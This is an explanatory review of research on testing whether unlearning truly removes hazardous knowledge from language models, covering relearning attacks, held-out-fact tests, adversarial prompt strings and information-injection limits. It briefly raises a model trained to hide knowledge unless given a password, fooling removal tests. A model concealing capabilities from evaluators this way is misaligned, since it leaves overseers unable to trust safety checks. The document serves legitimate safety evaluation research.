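Selective gradient masking (SGTM), a form of gradient routing, is more direct. One training run yields a model with the knowledge, and the developer then deletes the part of the network reserved for that knowledge to get an approximation of a model trained without it. Someone still has to check, at a small scale, that the second model relearns the knowledge as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

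All three substitutes estimate C(θ_ref) with unknown error, so they are better at exposing bad unlearning than at certifying good unlearning. If an unlearned model recovers in 40 steps and every substitute takes thousands, the exact value of C(θ_ref) hardly affects the conclusion that unlearning failed.

### What ratio should count as a pass

An experiment in the October paper shows how much depends on the choice. Rosati and colleagues used BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles into four topics. They scrubbed two of them, world news and business, by pushing the model's activations on those articles towards the patterns of the other two, sport and science. The model counted as recovered if it classified at least 75% of the articles on the scrubbed topics correctly and with reasonable confidence.

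| Model | Scrubbed topics | Kept topics | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all four topics | 91.7% | 82.4% | 0 |
| The same model after scrubbing | 53.4% | 96.3% | 252 |
| Pretrained, never taught the task | about 50% | 34.1% | 75 |
| Random weights | 50.0% | 21.7% | over 1,000 |

The scrubbed model passes easily against the pretrained model, with a ratio of 252/75, or about 3.4, but fails badly against the random one, with a ratio below 0.25. The random model is the wrong reference because it presumably spends most of its thousand steps learning basic language skills. The pretrained model is also an imperfect reference, because it had never learned to sort articles and got only 34.1% of the kept topics right.

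The definition calls for a model taught to recognise sport and science but never world news or business. Rosati and colleagues didn't train one, although they ran the whole experiment on a laptop. Even that model would have been an imperfect reference, because BERT's pretraining text may well have included world and business news, which again raises the question of what counts as the material to be unlearned.

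A ratio of 3.4 also doesn't prove thorough removal. In one run, rescaling cut the scrubbed model's recovery from 280 steps to 25. Against the pretrained model's 75 steps, that is a ratio of 0.33, a clear failure. Nobody tested whether rescaling would speed up the pretrained model by the same factor. If it did, the ratio would return to about 3.7 and the scrubbed model would pass again.

It is also hard to say how close to 1 the threshold ρ should be. The scrubbed model's 252 steps is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 67, about a quarter of the average. Three runs are too few to reliably distinguish a ratio of 0.9 from one of 1, so the test is too imprecise for a threshold of 0.9. A looser threshold, such as 0.5, would be easier to test, but a model that recovers twice as fast as the reference would pass.

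The threshold ρ should also be high enough that an untreated model fails. In the Deep Ignorance runs, the unfiltered model recovered in a median of 125 steps and the filtered model in 150, a ratio of 0.83, so the unfiltered model would pass at ρ = 0.8 despite having all its hazardous knowledge. The medians differ by only 25 steps, which is the interval between accuracy measurements, so the test barely separates the two models, and changing ρ would not fix that.

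One remedy is to put the untreated model on the scale too:

score = (C(θ) − C(θ_original)) / (C(θ_ref) − C(θ_original))

Here θ_original is the model before unlearning. If the original recovers in 40 steps, the reference in 400 and the unlearned model in 220, the score is 0.5, because the unlearned model is halfway between the other two. The score becomes erratic when the original and the reference recover in a similar number of steps, as they did in the October runs. This is useful because the tester can then see that they need a better attack or a better forget test before arguing about the threshold.

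## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

A model fine-tuned on the questions and answers of a forget test will score well on that test whether or not unlearning removed the knowledge. Comparing it with a model that was never trained on the material to be forgotten corrects for this, but few developers can afford to train one. The alternative is to choose the attacker's fine-tuning text so that it can't supply the answers.

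*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a dilemma in telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge. Fine-tuning on a few items from the forget set avoids leaking the answers but is a weak attack, while using many items makes the attack stronger and probably leaks some answers. Neither test has a baseline, so if the score returns after 400 steps, the tester can't tell from the step count whether the information was hidden or removed.

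### Facts that nobody could guess from one another

Their solution starts from a definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949, and imagine a world where the other answer was true. Unlearning has removed the fact if a model trained in that world and then unlearned would have the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

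I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the unlearned model's weights and I is mutual information, which is zero when the weights give no clue to the answer. The definition only works for questions that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge rules out an organisation a million years old, but it can't decide between 1948 and 1949.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

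1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from the others.
2. Unlearn all of them. The experiments used plain sentences for this, not the multiple-choice format of the later test.
3. Divide the facts at random into five parts, here of 157 facts each.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four parts, 628 facts in all, as multiple-choice questions.
5. Test it on the fifth part, which the attacker never saw.
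6. Repeat with other learning rates and another choice of held-out part, and use the learning rate that works best for the attacker.

The 628 facts used for fine-tuning contain no information about the held-out facts, so any gain on the held-out facts must have come from knowledge already in the weights. The fine-tuning works by getting the model to answer again. Since the unlearning treated all five parts alike, undoing it on four tends to undo it on the held-out fifth.

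### At least 88% of the accuracy comes back

The main experiments used Llama 3 with eight billion weights and three unlearning methods. One was RMU, and another was gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The third trained the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger report the result as a ratio:

recovery rate = (held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack) / (held-out accuracy of the original model after the same attack)

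The tests covered three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with near-duplicates removed. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets, provided unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. The MMLU questions were split by subject, so fine-tuning on some subjects recovered answers in quite different ones.

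The ratio doesn't correct for guessing, which gives 25% accuracy on four-choice questions. For example, if the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a recovered score of about 70%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores would lower the rate to about 83%, which is still most of the knowledge.

Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On the event years, RMU still left the forgotten facts recoverable at a setting that cut retained accuracy to 25%, so it severely damaged the model before it removed the information.

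Deeb and Roger also built a harder case for their test. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the information was certainly still in the weights. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, which pushed the model to hide individual facts instead of the whole topic. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%.

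The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, fine-tuning on some facts might not recover the others. A defence that slows fine-tuning could also make hidden knowledge look absent. Deeb and Roger tested Representation Noising, a defence of this kind, and recovered the knowledge only after a much wider search over learning rates and training lengths. A low score on the held-out facts is therefore weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than a high score is that it was hidden.

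### Why invented facts are easier to remove

Researchers often test unlearning on facts they have made up and fine-tuned into the model, because then they know what it learned and when. Deeb and Roger included a set of such facts that paired random names with random birth years. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the attack, so the facts were independent. After unlearning with RMU, the attack recovered most of the birth years. After the other two methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is roughly what a model that never saw the birth years would get if the original model knows nearly all of them.

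In Deeb and Roger's first draft, the attack recovered the information, but some names in the dataset appeared twice by mistake, with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, they fixed the dataset and reran the experiment, and two of the three methods seemed to have worked.

Tests on fine-tuned facts may therefore overstate how robust unlearning is. Fabien Roger discussed the correction in the comments on his forum post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. A commenter there proposed another explanation, that random birthdays may be easier to erase because they are unrelated and the model memorises each in isolation. Roger thought this plausible but pointed out that the exact years of historical events are isolated too, and they had behaved like the other pretraining facts. He put more weight on growing evidence that fine-tuning makes shallow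 changes that are easy to reverse.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, in models that handle both images and text. Knowledge of the invented items collapsed much faster under unlearning. But the models had learned those items through fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show whether the collapse was faster because the items were invented or because they were fine-tuned. A commenter on Roger's post suggested scattering invented facts through the pretraining text, which would separate the two.

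### Reviving knowledge with loosely related text

An attacker rarely has most of the forget set. Hu and colleagues recovered Hermione Granger's name from text that never mentioned her, and they also tried attacks with public material. They found online articles related to each of 15 WMDP questions and had a language model write paragraphs of general background that contained no direct answers. They then fine-tuned unlearned models on these paragraphs and asked them 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. Another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. In one case, the average score was 1.27 after unlearning with gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning.

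These grades are weaker evidence than the Hermione experiment. On one question about influenza, the original model declined to give instructions and still scored 8, because the grader rewarded relevant answers whether or not they were dangerous. The unlearned models often produced gibberish, so some of the gain may come from recovered fluency.

A smaller experiment by the same group shows how one piece of text can bring back another. They trained a model on lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared one, three or seven times, unlearned the lists, and then fine-tuned the model on copies that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times, the model produced it again in every test after 17 steps. When it had appeared three times, the model produced it in 23% of tests, and when it had appeared once, the model never did. Unlearning had made both names less likely without removing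 the association between them.

Hu and colleagues concluded that related text revives unlearned knowledge better than unrelated text, and results from BLUR, a later benchmark that ranked relearning texts by topic, supported this. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes it. In BLUR, texts closer to the topic could get more training steps because the collections differed in size, and BLUR measured recovery at a fixed point, although recovery often peaks earlier. When the comparison used equal steps and the best result from each run, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler text revived about as much knowledge as passages about Harry himself.

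The paper offers sentence structure as an alternative explanation. Its main test used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Unlearning a question like "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" mostly suppressed the stock phrase that opens the answer, and suppressed the name much less. Fine-tuning on the same kind of question about other authors restored the phrase, and the name came back with it. The experiment also included a control that many relearning studies lack, applying the same fine-tuning to a model trained without the unlearned authors. That model produced none of the names, even after 47 steps, so the fine-tuning text had not taught them.

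If this is right, developers should vary the wording of the forget set. Rewriting the questions in many forms before unlearning prevented recovery after 50 unlearning steps, and it did less damage to the model's knowledge of the other authors. However, the main test of this defence used only one kind of relearning text, and a determined attacker would try others. TOFU facts are also invented and taught by fine-tuning, which may make them easier to remove permanently.

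*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) offers a hypothesis that fits both the sentence-structure result and the held-out-facts result. Unlearning may add one shared mechanism that inhibits the answers in certain contexts, so any training that switches it off would bring them all back at once.

### Injecting as little information as possible

Relearning experiments can also err in the other direction, by counting knowledge that the test itself taught the model as a failure of unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a principle of *minimal information injection*, which requires a test to add as little new information to the model as possible.

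They show how easily a test can break this rule. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each fictitious author, and used a model released before TOFU existed. Fine-tuning it on 100 to 500 of the questions made it significantly better at questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered. The authors are separate people, but the questions evidently share patterns that help with guessing. A held-out set therefore isn't enough by itself. The tester also has to run the attack on a model that never knew the facts, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays. (The control in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found no such leak, probably because its model had to write out an author's full name instead of picking from four options.)

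Even an attack through the prompt can carry information. One earlier attack searched for a string of 100 tokens that, placed before any question, lifted an unlearned model to nearly 55% on WMDP-Bio. The string comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so it can hold up to

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Giving the right letter for 55% of about 1,300 four-choice questions takes roughly

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

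so in principle the string could contain the answers. In practice it almost certainly didn't, because the attackers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions and it had no access to the answers to the rest. Feng and colleagues therefore tried a direct test. They fine-tuned a small model on the WMDP-Bio questions until it had memorised them, and searched for a string using that model and seven questions. The same string raised the original small model from 39.9% to 53.8%. This shows that a prompt can improve the score of a model that had never undergone unlearning, though the string may have conveyed a knack for the format instead of any biology.

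Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state an *injection budget*, a limit on how much information an attack may add, much as a fixed bar limits the number of steps. Nobody yet has a good way to measure this amount, and Feng and colleagues call their own measures heuristic. Some attacks are convincing evidence of recovered knowledge even without an exact figure, because the data they add can't contain the answers. The paper cites an experiment in which fine-tuning an RMU model on five harmless examples from the retain set raised its score on the hundreds of questions in WMDP-Bio from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%.

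### Scoring points without knowing any biology

The forget test is part of the problem, because a model's score can rise without the model recovering any knowledge. An attack that only taught a model to pick the longest answer would raise its WMDP-Bio score from 25% to 46%, more than half the way to the 60% that several experiments use as their target.

O'Brien and colleagues guard against such tricks with their 868-question subset and their 1,076-question answer-only test. The answer-only test adjusts each answer's probability for its length and leaves out questions that require seeing all the options, such as those with "All of the above".

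The two formats can give different results for the same attack. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked the activations of their filtered models, scores rose on multiple choice but not on the answer-only test. They suspect the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap with the prompt attack, which reached 53.9% on WMDP-Bio when they read off the most probable letter but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. The higher figure is only eight points above the longest-answer rule's score.

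Hu and colleagues saw the same thing with RMU, where relearning easily restored multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions. Someone building a weapon needs written answers, so sentence completion is the better measure of danger. Multiple choice can still reveal information that the model can't yet write out, provided the answers are hard to guess. That is probably true of the event years in Deeb and Roger's experiment, since the options are all four-digit numbers, and the recovery rate there was as high as on the other sets.

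A narrow test can also make unlearning look better than it is. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that a model can suppress its answers to particular phrasings of a question but keep the underlying knowledge. Tests that also included indirect and reversed questions showed that every method had left more of the targeted knowledge in place than the usual test had detected.

### The open-book test

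The most extreme way to inject information is to put the answer in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues did this on purpose with biology abstracts, in a test they call "open-book". Each question had to be one that experts could answer unaided, that others would find hard, and that anyone could answer with the abstract. A closed-book version leaves the abstract out.

The filtered models succeeded on the open-book version by reading the material they were given, so their success isn't evidence against filtering as a way to remove knowledge. It suggests, however, that a model can lack the knowledge and still be unsafe, because an attacker can connect it to a search tool.

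No defence withstood fine-tuning together with the open book, which isn't surprising. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, but it had already failed after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, and filtering was never meant to stop a model from using what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this ability to use supplied text could be useful in a closed model. A company could train a model without the dangerous material and give only trusted users access to a database that contains it.

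### When facts imply one another

The held-out test needs independent facts, but hazardous knowledge isn't made up of independent facts. To get independent questions, Deeb and Roger had to cut WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. Their filter was so strict that they could probably have kept most of the questions it removed. They also dropped questions that test a skill, because learning to solve some of them helps with the rest. The method therefore can't test whether a model has lost the ability to program or plan an experiment.

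When facts support one another, a model may be able to rebuild a forgotten fact from those it kept. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps the chains of supporting facts that lead to each target and counts a chain as broken once the model has lost any link. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) accounts for such connections when scoring existing methods and finds that the usual tests often greatly overestimate how much the model has forgotten. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), Shah, Hu and Le found that a fact's connections to other knowledge help predict whether it will leak after unlearning. They used this to build a tool that estimates, before unlearning, which prompts are likely to leak.

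Held-out results are also ambiguous when the facts are connected. If fine-tuning on half of virology improves a model on the other half, the model may have retained knowledge of that other half or may be inferring it from what the attacker supplied. Telling these apart requires a comparison with a model that never knew either half, which the held-out test was meant to make unnecessary.

### Roger's case for removing information

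In his forum post, Roger argues that developers should aim to remove information from the weights, not merely make it hard to reach. A new jailbreak could expose bioweapons knowledge that a model has only learned to hide, but not knowledge that has been removed. He also thinks removal would help against AI systems that turn hostile. A system that knows no virology would struggle to threaten anyone with a virus, and developers could verify that it lacks this knowledge more easily than they could check its intentions.

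One commenter thought the held-out test might be too strict. Even if someone used a "magical scalpel" to remove everything about Harry Potter from a model, this could leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole, so that a little fine-tuning on the books would let the model fill in the rest. Roger replied that an attacker could use such a hole too. For example, if every fact about Harry Potter were reversed in the model, anyone who noticed could recover the truth by reversing its answers.

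Roger's reply seems right for independent facts. If fine-tuning on some birthdays lets the model produce others that nobody could guess, the model must still have contained that information in some form. The objection is stronger for Harry Potter, because parts of the story suggest the rest.

Roger himself raised a more troubling possibility. If someone found a way to make a model resistant to fine-tuning, they could also make it hide its knowledge of a subject unless the prompt contains a password. The knowledge would still be in the weights, but the held-out test would wrongly indicate that it was gone. He doubts that anyone will manage this against an attacker with full access and decent resources, and results from tamper-resistant training so far support his view.

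He also accepts that removal can't cover everything. The knowledge a model uses to help students with hacking puzzles can also help criminals, and a capable model can work out missing facts or read them in its prompt. He expects rediscovery to become a larger problem as models improve, and doesn't expect the approach to work on a superintelligent model.

Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't require removing knowledge, since knowledge that no attacker can reach does no harm. They prefer removal because researchers have repeatedly overestimated how well models resist attempts to extract hidden knowledge. But a model that passes their test can still be dangerous. Someone with the right papers may be able to teach it the subject for a few hundred dollars, and Deeb and Roger deliberately exclude this attack by ruling out any text that contains the answers.
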